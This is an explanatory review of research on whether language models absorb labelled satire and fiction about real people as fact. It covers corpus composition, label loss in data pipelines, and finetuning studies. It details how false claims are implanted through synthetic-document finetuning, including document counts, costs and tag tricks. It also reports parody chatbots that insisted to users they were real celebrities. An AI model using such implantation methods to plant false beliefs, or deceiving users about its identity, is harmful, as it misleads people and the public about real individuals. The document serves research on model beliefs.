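# Do language models learn that a story about a real person is fiction, or do they learn the story as fact?

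## What would it mean for a model to learn the label instead of the claim?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. The collection includes encyclopedias, newspapers and court records, but also satire, fan fiction and parody accounts, some of which use the names of real people. Human readers can usually recognize the invented material by a sign in or around the text, such as a disclaimer, a tag, a parody notice or the name of the site. The term *fiction label* covers every sign of that kind.

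Models make false statements about real people, some of which are now the subject of lawsuits. Labelled fiction in the training data is one possible source, and its importance depends on what a model learns from such text. From a labelled joke about a real person, for example, a model might learn that the joke exists, or it might learn the joke's content as a fact about the person and answer later questions accordingly. We call the second outcome *absorption*.

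In an invented example, a satirical site called the Capitol Gull publishes an article under the heading "Satire" in which US Senator Adela Quist tells reporters, "I only vote on bills I can lift." Quist never said this. The article ends up in a model's training data, and a user later asks the model what Senator Quist thinks of long bills. If the model learned the label, it may mention the quotation, but it attributes it to a satirical article. If it learned the claim instead, it answers that she votes only on bills she can lift. It's also possible that one article among billions leaves no usable trace in the model. An evaluation has to distinguish this case from learning the label, because the user gets no false information in either one.

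### How the article gets into the model

Next-token training works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training program feeds the model the opening of a text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then shifts the weights slightly, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable, and moves on to the next position. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives in its standard form:

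P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training maximises the logarithm of this product, summed over all the documents. The formula has no term for whether a document is true, so the model fits the collection, including its biases. One bias is that some facts appear more often than others. *PretrainRL* (2026) names this as a primary source of hallucination, in which a model produces a false statement as if it were fact.

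Finetuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. The procedure is the same as in the original training, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the size and quality of the data as the main difference. Researchers who study what a model learns from labelled fiction mostly use finetuning, because training a large model from scratch for every test would cost far too much.

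The user could also paste the Capitol Gull's article into the conversation and ask about it there. This is in-context reading, in which the weights do not change and the model can see the heading "Satire" when it answers. In out-of-context learning, the article is absent and the model draws on whatever training left in its weights. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, studied this by finetuning models on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answers in German. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a model prompted to act as Pangolin replied in German, even though the prompt did not include the description. Models failed the task under ordinary finetuning but succeeded once the researchers added paraphrases of each description. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses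 the related term "out-of-context reasoning" more narrowly, for conclusions that require inference when none of the steps appear in the prompt.

How well a model understands a text in its prompt is poor evidence of what it would learn from training on that text. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a model one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, either in its prompt or through finetuning. The texts put the name before the description, while the test supplied the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly perfect with all the texts in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after finetuning on them. The gap narrowed when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, and closed when the researchers added reworded and reversed versions to the training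 texts. Still, a chatbot that correctly identifies the Quist article as satire when a user pastes it in may have learned something quite different from training on it.

### Two conditional probabilities

Write L for the heading "Satire" and A for the words of the article that follow it, a₁, a₂ and so on. Training on the page raises

P(A | L) = P(a₁ | L) × P(a₂ | L, a₁) × P(a₃ | L, a₁, a₂) × …

The user's question, Q, arrives with no heading above it. If C is an answer to the effect that Quist really said the line, the user's risk of hearing it is

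P(C | Q)

Neither of these probabilities determines the other. Two models could both give the quotation a probability of 0.9 when it follows the heading and the article's opening. When asked the question alone, one could give C a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.6. Their loss on the article, the error that training reduces, would be the same, so training on the article would not favor the model that learned the label.

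A model could in principle keep the two apart by sorting texts into kinds. Its answer to the bare question would then be a mixture:

P(C | Q) = P(satire | Q) × P(C | Q, satire) + P(fact | Q) × P(C | Q, fact)

"Satire" and "fact" are the kinds of text the model is in effect continuing. Learning the label means that training on the article raises P(C | Q, satire) but leaves P(C | Q, fact) near zero. A serious question makes satire an unlikely continuation, so the model leaves the joke out of its answer. Absorption means that training also raises P(C | Q, fact), which is the problem. A real network may not separate the two kinds of text this neatly.

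Next-token training gives a model some incentive to distinguish truthful texts from unreliable ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a toy case where each text states two facts, and a hidden switch makes both true or both random. With 100 possible answers and nine in ten texts truthful, a model that ignores the switch can do no better than always give the true second answer a probability of 0.901. By the paper's formulas, its average loss is about 0.78, against 0.46 for a model that correctly identifies the kind of text. The gain is large, but it comes while the model is reading, when the first statement can indicate whether the second is reliable. Training provides no comparable benefit for remembering which kind of text a statement came from when a user asks about a senator months later.

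An experiment with web addresses comes close to testing the gap between the two probabilities directly. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the source's address before each training document and computed the loss on the document alone, so the model learned P(A | L) with the address as L. A model trained only on documents with addresses scored 28.8 percent on a set of school science questions posed without one, while a model trained in the ordinary way scored 42.7 percent. Using documents without addresses for the last tenth of training removed this deficit. So a model can learn things from labelled text that it does not fully reproduce when the label is missing, which would be desirable for satire. But the experiment overstates the effect to expect from a fiction label, because those models had never seen text without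 an address, whereas most text in an ordinary collection carries no fiction label, and a model trained on it is used to unlabelled questions.

Labels also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial grammars, found that putting labels in front of the training text can make a model worse at inferring a text's hidden type from a short passage, and users' questions are usually short.

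Models also cannot be counted on to favour truth in general. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main comparison put 59 percent of its probability on the correct solution, where 50 would mean no preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it put 48.8 percent there. Correct solutions did have some advantage over a false rule of a different construction, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. A quotation repeated in the same words in every copy is more like the consistent errors than the random ones, though results from mathematical problems may not carry over to claims about the Senate.

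The remaining factors are other documents and the way a change in the weights spills over from one context into another. Hundreds of ordinary news reports on Quist's views would push P(C | Q) towards what she did say. Only experiments can show how far the joke spills over, and they need a way to measure it.

### What researchers mean by "belief"

That measure is usually called *belief*, though philosophers dispute whether the word applies to language models. Most experimenters use it in a limited sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test models against the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming it has one. They put 16 different questions and decisions to a model about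 each of 500 cases in a given domain, such as patients who might have kidney disease. From some of the responses they inferred a single number for the model's supposed degree of belief, then used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time; weaker models were much less coherent. The cases were described in the prompt, so the result supports using the word *belief* but is not evidence about facts learned in training.

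*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest set of tests for facts learned in training. It studies implanted claims, which are false statements that researchers deliberately train into a model, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The most effective method in the paper, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on tens of thousands of machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all assume the claim is true. The researchers then test for belief in three ways.

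The researchers test whether the model uses the higher temperature in related tasks by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For Quist, one might ask the model for a speech introducing her at a conference on parliamentary procedure. If the speech includes the line about lifting bills as a biographical detail, the model has done more than memorise a sentence.

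To test whether a belief survives challenge, researchers warn the model that its recent training included something false and tell it to reason from first principles, or they have a second model argue against the claim for four turns. A model that had learned the Quist quotation as fact would keep defending it after a user objected that it sounded like a joke.

To test how a model internally represents an implanted claim, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity while it processes statements known to be true or false. Then they check whether the probe classifies the implanted claim as true or false.

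The tests can give different results, which is why there is more than one. A model that was only instructed to accept a false claim used it readily in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Another model, finetuned to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied that law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. A single *belief rate*, the share of answers that treat the implanted claim as true, therefore depends a lot on which questions are asked.

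Results from two of the tests are also ambiguous. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) put models under social and philosophical pressure without offering any evidence, and found conversations in which they gave up well-established truths. Some agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to their friendship. Newer models held out longer. So if a model drops the Quist quotation under pressure, that doesn't prove it never absorbed the claim, because it may be yielding to the user. In the other test, a stricter version of the probes told most implanted falsehoods apart from true statements, but Slocum and colleagues warn that the difference may reflect quirks of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

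They put a meaningless tag in front of every synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss, so the model learned to predict the text given the tag. The finetuned model then brought up the implanted subject less often in unrelated conversations, but it believed the claim almost as strongly. A prefix can evidently control when a model mentions something without controlling whether the model treats it as true. This tag had no meaning, but even prefixes that declared the document false did little to weaken belief in plausible claims. So if a model doesn't bring up the joke about the senator in everyday use, that is only weak evidence that it learned the label, and testing this requires asking it about the senator directly.

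### Three kinds of material, three places for a label

The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, told the US Supreme Court that parody works only if it plausibly mimics the original. Its brief, which supported a man who had spoofed his local police, cited the paper's own habit of copying the dry tone of wire reports. Fortune (2022), reporting on the brief, noted that people have more than once republished The Onion's invented stories as true, including one naming Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive. When satire imitates the news more closely, its wording gives fewer signs that it is invented, so recognizing it depends more on the label.

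Real-person fiction is fan fiction whose characters are living or historical people. Its writers borrow a celebrity's public persona and add material from interviews and documentaries, so true and invented details appear in the same paragraph. A story about Quist might get her state and committee right but invent a love affair. The narrative style usually reveals the genre, but not which details are real.

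Labelled impersonation speaks in the person's own voice, typically from a social media account identified as a parody. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy requires such accounts to carry a parody label, to start the account name with a word such as "parody" or "fake", and to include one of these words in the profile description. It does not require any of them to appear in the posts themselves. *Beto O'Rourke Parody Account Suspended Until It Adds the Word 'Fake'*, from the digital-rights group EFF, describes the enforcement of such a requirement against an account that mocked the Texas politician's blogging style.

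The label's position matters because a model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. A label can be in the same sentence as the claim, as in "In a Capitol Gull spoof, Senator Quist says she only votes on bills she can lift." Anyone who copies that sentence copies the label too. The label can also be elsewhere in the document. A heading can influence how the model predicts the quotation that follows, but a disclaimer at the foot of the page comes too late. The model has already learned the quotation as the continuation of something that reads like news, and the disclaimer only trains it to predict disclaimers after such articles. Or the label can be outside the text, in the site's name, an archive's tags or an account's profile. Training then raises plain P(A), with no L in it, unless whoever assembled the collection kept the label and attached it to the words.

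## How does invented material about real people enter training data, and does its label survive?

Open research takes most of its training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the Capitol Gull's article can enter that archive the same way as any other page. It is harder to establish how common satire, fan fiction and parody are in the archive, and whether their labels are still attached when training starts.

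### How much of a corpus is invented

The most detailed figures come from an open corpus of 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used trained classifiers to sort its pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Creative writing, which they define as short stories, chapters from novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9 percent of the tokens, or nearly four billion.

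The share changes a lot when developers apply a quality filter, a program that scores pages so that only the highest-scoring ones go into training. Wettig and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu, which favours pages with educational value, with the DCLM filter, which favours pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Share of tokens (percent), from Wettig and colleagues | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM filter |
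|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Entertainment (a topic, so it overlaps with the rows above) | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

The study has no separate category for satire. A good spoof of a wire report could easily pass for a news article in the format categories, and the topic categories put humour under entertainment, with celebrities, films and nightlife. The study therefore gives no figure for satire or for fiction about real people, and the 1.9 percent probably excludes most of the satire.

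Some developers also add books to their training data. An investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction, according to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026).

Chat logs are another possible source of fiction. WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to publication. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a language model to classify WildChat's 573,453 English conversations and found that 34 percent included a request for fiction. About half of those requests were for fan fiction. Only 2 percent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations, and counting one conversation per user cuts the share from 34 percent to 7.1 percent.

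Role-play, in which the chatbot speaks as a character, is a narrower category. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) puts it at 3.0 percent of conversations in a sample from WildChat, 9.3 percent in one from LMSYS and 7.6 percent in one from ShareGPT, all public collections. Role-play is much more common on some services. *State of AI* (2026) reports that role-play and programming are the dominant uses of OpenRouter, which gives access to many different models. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) examined the opening messages of 2.1 million characters on Character.AI, where users build chatbots for one another. They could link roughly one in four characters to a specific fandom, but their definition of a fandom covers real as well as fictional worlds, so this is not a count of invented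 people.

The label can get lost when a chatbot writes fiction about a real person on request. The actor Matthew Broderick appears in more than 200 of one WildChat user's conversations, and one prompt asks for a "fictional article" about Broderick starring in a film of *The Catcher in the Rye*. The chatbot's article need not repeat the word "fictional". If it doesn't, anyone who posts the article online without the request, or trains a model on the replies alone, removes the label.

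### What a model would lose without fiction

A developer worried about this could leave fiction out of the training data, but that would make the model worse at predicting words in novels. Roland and So tried to measure this effect by training two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts hidden words in a passage. Both versions trained on two billion words, one using only Wikipedia and the other taking a quarter of its words from novels. On novels that were in neither training set, the Wikipedia version correctly predicted 54 percent of the hidden words and the mixed version 66 percent.

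On unseen Wikipedia articles, the mixed version did slightly worse overall, at 63 percent against 65, but it was better at a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want", "could" and "would". These words help keep track of people, what they think and what might happen. Roland and So also looked at the passages from novels where training on fiction had helped most. All had several characters, and typically one character worked out another's intentions from an expression or gesture, such as a clenched jaw. This improvement presumably helps a chatbot hold a conversation.

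None of what novels contribute depends on the characters being real. Personal names were among the words on which the mixed version of BERT did worst compared with the Wikipedia version. So a developer could perhaps drop fiction about real people and keep most of the benefit of novels. Roland and So did not test that, though, and BERT is tiny by current standards.

### Tags stored apart from the story

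The largest documented case of fan fiction entering a dataset concerns Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site that held 17.8 million works in June 2026 and lists real-person fiction among its fandoms. *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, published by AO3's parent body, the Organization for Transformative Works, explains that Common Crawl had been copying the site. In December 2022 AO3 added code asking Common Crawl to stop, but it could not remove its stories from existing datasets.

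Then in 2025 someone posted a separate copy of the archive on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* gives its size as about 12.6 million works. Hugging Face disabled access after a copyright takedown notice, but that does not delete the copies people already have, and the page still shows 2,244 downloads in a month. Many writers responded by restricting their stories to logged-in users, according to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an entry in the fan-run wiki Fanlore.

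Each entry in the dataset keeps the story in a field called "text" and the fandom, characters and warnings in a separate field called "metadata". A developer who trains a model on the text field alone leaves out these tags. Other datasets contain tags without the stories. Hugging Face's *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset* covers about 13 million works but includes none of their text.

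Attaching the tags to the stories would help, but not in every case. AO3 asks authors to mark fiction about real people with the "RPF" version of a fandom tag, so a story about the actors in Marvel's films, rather than their characters, belongs under "Marvel Cinematic Universe RPF". But authors may choose a generic tag such as "Unspecified Fandom" instead, and character tags are optional. The volunteers who standardise the tags also follow different conventions for different professions. A love story about Senator Quist would probably end up under "American (US) Political RPF", but the standard tag for Britney Spears in the AO3 guidelines is "Britney Spears (Musician)". That tag doesn't indicate fiction and looks like the title of an encyclopedia entry, so a model that saw it above a story might well treat it as one. In such cases the name of the archive would be a better label than the tag.

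### A parody notice that the text contradicts

Even when an impersonation is labelled, the speaker may deny the label. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, published in August 2025, describes dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp using celebrities' names and likenesses. Users built many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two "parody" Taylor Swifts. Meta's rules banned direct impersonation, though a spokesman said celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Many of the chatbots had that label, but some did not.

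During several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real celebrities. The employee's Swift chatbots invited a tester to the singer's Nashville home and tour bus. Users on the platform could check for a parody label, but a transcript of the conversation may not include one. Without the label, the transcript contains a real name, a real city and an invented invitation, all in the first person, and its only statement about who is speaking is false.

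It isn't known whether any of these conversations became training data, and Reuters does not address the question. The volume could be considerable, since the employee's chatbots alone had more than 10 million interactions with users before Meta removed them, though some of those chatbots portrayed characters who were not celebrities.

### One article on its way into a corpus

The Capitol Gull's article is easier to follow because Wettig and colleagues documented how they turned raw web pages into training text. They did not measure what happened to labels, so the losses described here are inferred from what each step does. Suppose the page has, from top to bottom, a banner with the site's name and the motto "Washington's least reliable newspaper", the heading "Satire", the article with Quist's line about lifting bills, and the closing notice "All quotations on this site are invented."

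The first step is text extraction, which turns the code of a web page into plain text. Wettig and colleagues started from 1.64 trillion tokens of extracted text. Extraction programs commonly try to keep the main text and discard menus, banners and footers, which would remove the motto and the closing notice. If the banner is an image, it has no text to extract. The page's address is kept, but usually in a field separate from the text, as the AO3 tags are.

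Most pages' formats can still be recognised without the web address. When Wettig and colleagues withheld it from their format classifier, the classifier's agreement with the larger model it was trained to imitate fell only from 91.8 to 88.9 percent. Deadpan satire is probably an exception.

Next, a set of rules removes what the researchers call noisy web artifacts. A rule against very short lines, such as leftover menu items, would also delete the one-word heading "Satire."

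Deduplication then removes repeated text. Together with the rules, it reduced the corpus from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Some programs compare whole documents, which leaves the notice in place as long as the articles differ. Others compare paragraphs, and these remove more labels from sites that use the same wording more consistently. The Gull prints the same notice under every article, so the program keeps only the first copy it finds.

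The remaining documents still have to fit the length of text the model processes at once, in this case 2,048 tokens. Developers often join documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals. If the Quist quotation comes 400 tokens after the heading, the chance that a cut separates them is about 400 in 2,048, or 20 percent. The model then trains on the quotation without the heading. With sequences of 8,192 tokens the chance drops to 5 percent, so this is a minor problem for short articles, but it's a bigger one for books. A novel of 100,000 words fills about 65 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and only one of them contains the usual copyright-page disclaimer about resemblance to real people.

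The label can also disappear before any of this processing, when people repeat the joke elsewhere. A blogger quotes Quist's line without naming the Gull, a commenter paraphrases it, and someone adds it to a list of silly things politicians said. Real-person fiction can spread the same way. Fansplaining's *The RPF Question*, a history of the genre, describes blurry boundaries between fan fiction, celebrity fandom and conspiracy theories, so an invented affair could easily turn into a rumour.

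These copies end up in parts of the corpus that are much larger than creative writing. Blogs and comment sections together make up 31 percent of the cleaned tokens, and 38 percent after the DCLM filter. Deduplication removes exact repeats but misses many paraphrases, which helped models most in the finetuning experiments on fictional chatbots and celebrities described earlier. A model is therefore more likely to absorb a joke that many people retell in their own words than the original article, even if every processing step preserves the original's label.

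### What outsiders cannot check

All of this concerns open corpora. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish theirs, and Roland and So call it notoriously difficult to find out what a model's training data contains. Outsiders cannot check whether a particular satirical article was in the data, how many unlabelled copies were included with it, or whether the developer attached site names and tags to the text. The same is true of the AO3 scrape and companies' own chat logs.

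The open corpora are only a rough guide to the closed ones. Wettig and colleagues compared two filters applied to the same web pages, and creative writing made up four times as large a share of one filter's output as of the other's. The share left by a commercial developer's filter could be within that range or outside it, and the developer may also train on books it bought or conversations it kept.

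A false answer from a commercial chatbot is hard to interpret. If the chatbot states the Quist joke as fact, its model may have been trained on labeled copies and failed to learn from the label, or it may have been trained only on copies that had no label. Researchers can separate these explanations by writing the training documents themselves and including the label.

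## Do models believe documents that say they are false?

In the finetuning experiments that have tested this, models mostly believe documents that say they are false, at least when the false claim is plausible. The fullest evidence is in an appendix to *Believe It or Not*, where Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document they used to implant a claim.

### How the claims got into the model

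The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false claims into four classes by how strongly each conflicts with what the model had already learned.

| Class of claim | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
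| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The Johnson claim is the most like the Quist joke, because it is about something a real person could easily have done. Johnson in fact joined LIV Golf, a Saudi-backed league.

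The documents for each claim started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. A language model turned the description into ideas for news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, wrote the documents, and then criticised and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web texts to keep the model from constantly bringing up the claim. They then finetuned a fresh copy of Llama on each claim's mixture.

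To measure belief, they had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judge whether each answer fitted the false version of events or the true one. They left out ambiguous answers. If F answers fit the false version and T fit the true one, then

belief rate = F / (F + T)

When the documents carried no warning, the method implanted most claims firmly, though egregious ones were more fragile. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Extra reasoning also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to look for contradictions and gave it up to 1,200 tokens to do so. It switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most a tenth of cases.

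### A warning on every document

The researchers then repeated the training with disclaimers. A generic disclaimer identified the document as synthetic text, placed in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer one added a summary of the invented world and pointed out which parts were false. They also tried a conspicuous warning, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan".

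All three weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the other claims. Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the documents with synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant. A warning at the start of the user's question worked slightly better than one at the start of the assistant's reply, but again only for egregious claims. Of everything they tried, only an instruction in the chat to pretend that the claim was true prevented belief in the other claims as well.

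When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and identified the content as false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama rated the documents on most claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with a warning. Training on them still changed its answers. After training, each model rated the documents about the claim it was trained on as more realistic than the original Llama had, and for some plausible claims as more realistic than actual web pages.

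Two other changes that might have made the model more sceptical also had no noticeable effect on how much it believed the claims. In one, the researchers first trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining how this kind of finetuning implants false beliefs. In the other, they replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous or invented ones, or removed them.

The researchers' scoring could hide some effect of the warnings because the belief rate leaves out ambiguous answers. Suppose that, without a warning, 90 of 100 answers fit the false claim, 5 fit the truth and 5 are ambiguous. The belief rate is 90/95, or about 95 percent. If a warning made the model much more hesitant, the counts might be 54, 3 and 43, and the rate would still be 54/57, or about 95 percent. Slocum and colleagues also use multiple-choice questions, which don't allow hedging, so a large hidden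 effect is unlikely. But the two models in this example would have the same belief rate on open questions, even though a hesitant answer about Senator Quist would serve a user better than a confident false one.

The warnings also differ from most fiction labels. They call the documents fake in wording that hardly ever appears on real web pages, whereas a heading such as "Satire" is common and comes with a recognisable style of writing.

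### Ed Sheeran and the invented dentist

Penman (2026) ran a second set of tests in *Epistemic Goggles* as baselines for a proposed remedy. The tests use Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and a different kind of label, a strongly worded statement placed both before and after each document. One such statement calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end", which is closer to a fiction label than anything in the Llama experiments.

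Penman used four test sets. One is about the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Paris Olympics, and another is about Brennan Reeve Holloway, an invented dentist in Portland. For each of these, Penman finetuned the model for 656 steps on about 10,000 documents mixed with as many ordinary texts. The other two sets cover 24 invented novelists and 50 invented entities, each from a different field. For each novelist or entity, Penman finetuned the model separately for 20 steps on only one paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

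Every five steps, the model answered five questions about the claim, and a judge sorted the answers. The judge marked an answer as absorbed if it presented the claim as true, even indirectly, for example by giving opening hours for Holloway's practice. Coherent answers that treated the claim as false were marked as resisted, and degenerate text had its own category. Some tests of the remedy added a fourth category for answers that also named the source of the planted claim. GPT-5.5 judged the Sheeran and dentist answers using separate criteria for each question, while Qwen3-8B itself judged the other two sets. Penman spot-checked the judgments by hand and with another model.

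The *resisted rate* is the share of answers in the resisted category. For the two long runs, it is an average over the last 13 checks.

| Resisted rate, from Penman | Labelled documents | Unlabelled documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.07 |
| Invented dentist | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.20 |
| Invented novelists | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Mixed invented entities | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |

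The label raised the resisted rate in only one of the four sets, by five percentage points. If the model had learned the label, the values in the left-hand column would be close to 1. In the dentist set, the resisted rate was lower with the label than without it, but that comparison rests on one invented person and has a very wide margin of error, so it's weak evidence that labels backfire.

The invented novelists provide the cleanest test because Qwen3-8B had no prior information about them. Some of its resistance to the Olympic story could come from what it had already learned about Sheeran. It could identify the novelists as fictional only by learning this from the label, and it did so in about 1 percent of answers. Not all of the other 99 percent necessarily treated the novelists as real, since incoherent answers also count as a failure to resist. But in the two long runs, for which Penman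 plots all the categories, the baseline models' answers shifted from neutral towards belief as the documents accumulated, and the label did little to slow this shift.

The Sheeran result is hard to reconcile with the findings on Llama. Warnings weakened Llama's belief in egregious claims, but the label made no difference to belief in the Sheeran story, even though a pop singer winning an Olympic sprint is hardly plausible. Perhaps an 8-billion-weight model has learned too little about athletics to distinguish the story from a plausible one, or perhaps the labels' wording or the judges' scoring explains the difference. The evidence that warnings help with absurd claims comes mainly from one study, and Sheeran is the only real person in Penman's four sets.

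### Small adapters

Both studies trained an adapter instead of the whole model. The usual method, called LoRA, freezes the model's existing weights and adds a small trainable correction to each layer. If a layer normally multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W₀, the adapted layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

and training changes only A and B. These are long, narrow tables whose width is called the rank. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Penman used, A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1 percent as many.

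Penman's remedy is evidence that even such a small correction has room for "there is an invented story in which Sheeran won the race", although ordinary training taught the adapter only "Sheeran won the race". The remedy changes how the adapter learns but not its size, and the resulting models identified the planted content as fictional in roughly nine out of ten answers.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the size of the adapter, using unlabelled documents. One pass through the documents implanted claims much less well at rank 1, the smallest possible, than at their usual rank of 64, but ten passes at rank 1 restored most of the effect. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion weights, training implanted six unlabelled false claims at least as strongly in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

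### One claim at a time

Training a separate copy of the model for each claim is a more serious limitation, because every warning in each run is attached to the same claim. On the web, the heading "Satire" appears above thousands of unrelated jokes, which gives a model far more opportunity to learn what the heading means in general.

Experiments that test a single claim can also make a label look effective when it isn't. In one informal finetuning experiment, attributing a false document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert reject it, seemed to reduce the model's belief in it much more than stating that the document was false. The experimenter later thought phrasing explained most of the difference. Some versions apparently mentioned athletics or medals, which may have taught the model to disbelieve that particular claim without teaching it to heed labels. To detect this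 problem, researchers need to test many claims with the same label wording.

Models can absorb many false claims at once. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one small Llama model, then trained a probe on its internal activity to tell the false claims from the true ones. The probe missed all the false claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. But none of the documents used to implant the false claims were labeled as false.

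Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 false claims in one run, and in other runs used up to 10,000 claims with 100 documents each. They put a tag stating the claim before each document and excluded the tag from the loss. They wanted the model to believe any claim placed in the tag, and on simple questions it largely did. For claims the model had never trained on, the share of answers that acted on the tagged claim without citing the tag rose from 0.09 before training to 0.86 after training on 10,000 claims.

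When the researchers removed the tag, the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest of the three rates they tried, the model believed the false claims no more often than an untrained model did. At twice and four times that rate, it believed them even without the tag. So training can tie a claim to a tag and keep it out of ordinary answers, but the separation is fragile.

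This isn't evidence that a model would learn to discount satire, because the tag asserted the claim, whereas a fiction label denies it. The researchers' final training mixture also included ordinary untagged questions with answers from the original model, which directly trained the model to keep tagged claims out of untagged conversations. A typical web corpus has no such examples. Still, the result suggests that tests with one claim and a high learning rate could underestimate how well a model can keep labelled text separate.

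### How many documents it takes

The large number of training documents is another reason for caution. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim, without warnings that the claims were false. Models typically started to believe a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the plausible claims was already high on direct questions, while belief in egregious claims increased with more documents.

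Other researchers using this technique report similar amounts. *Propensities Please* (2026) found good recall after about one million tokens and settled on two million, split into about 1,000 documents. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of the evaluation group Apollo Research report good results with 20.5 million tokens in about 9,600 documents.

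A single satirical article supplies far less text than this. If the Capitol Gull's piece on Senator Quist runs to 500 tokens and a hundred blogs each retell it at the same length, the total is about 50,000 tokens, one-twentieth of the lower threshold. That text would also be a much smaller share of the training data. Documents about the claim made up half of the training texts in the Llama experiments, whereas even a million tokens would be 0.0005 percent of the 200-billion-token web corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied.

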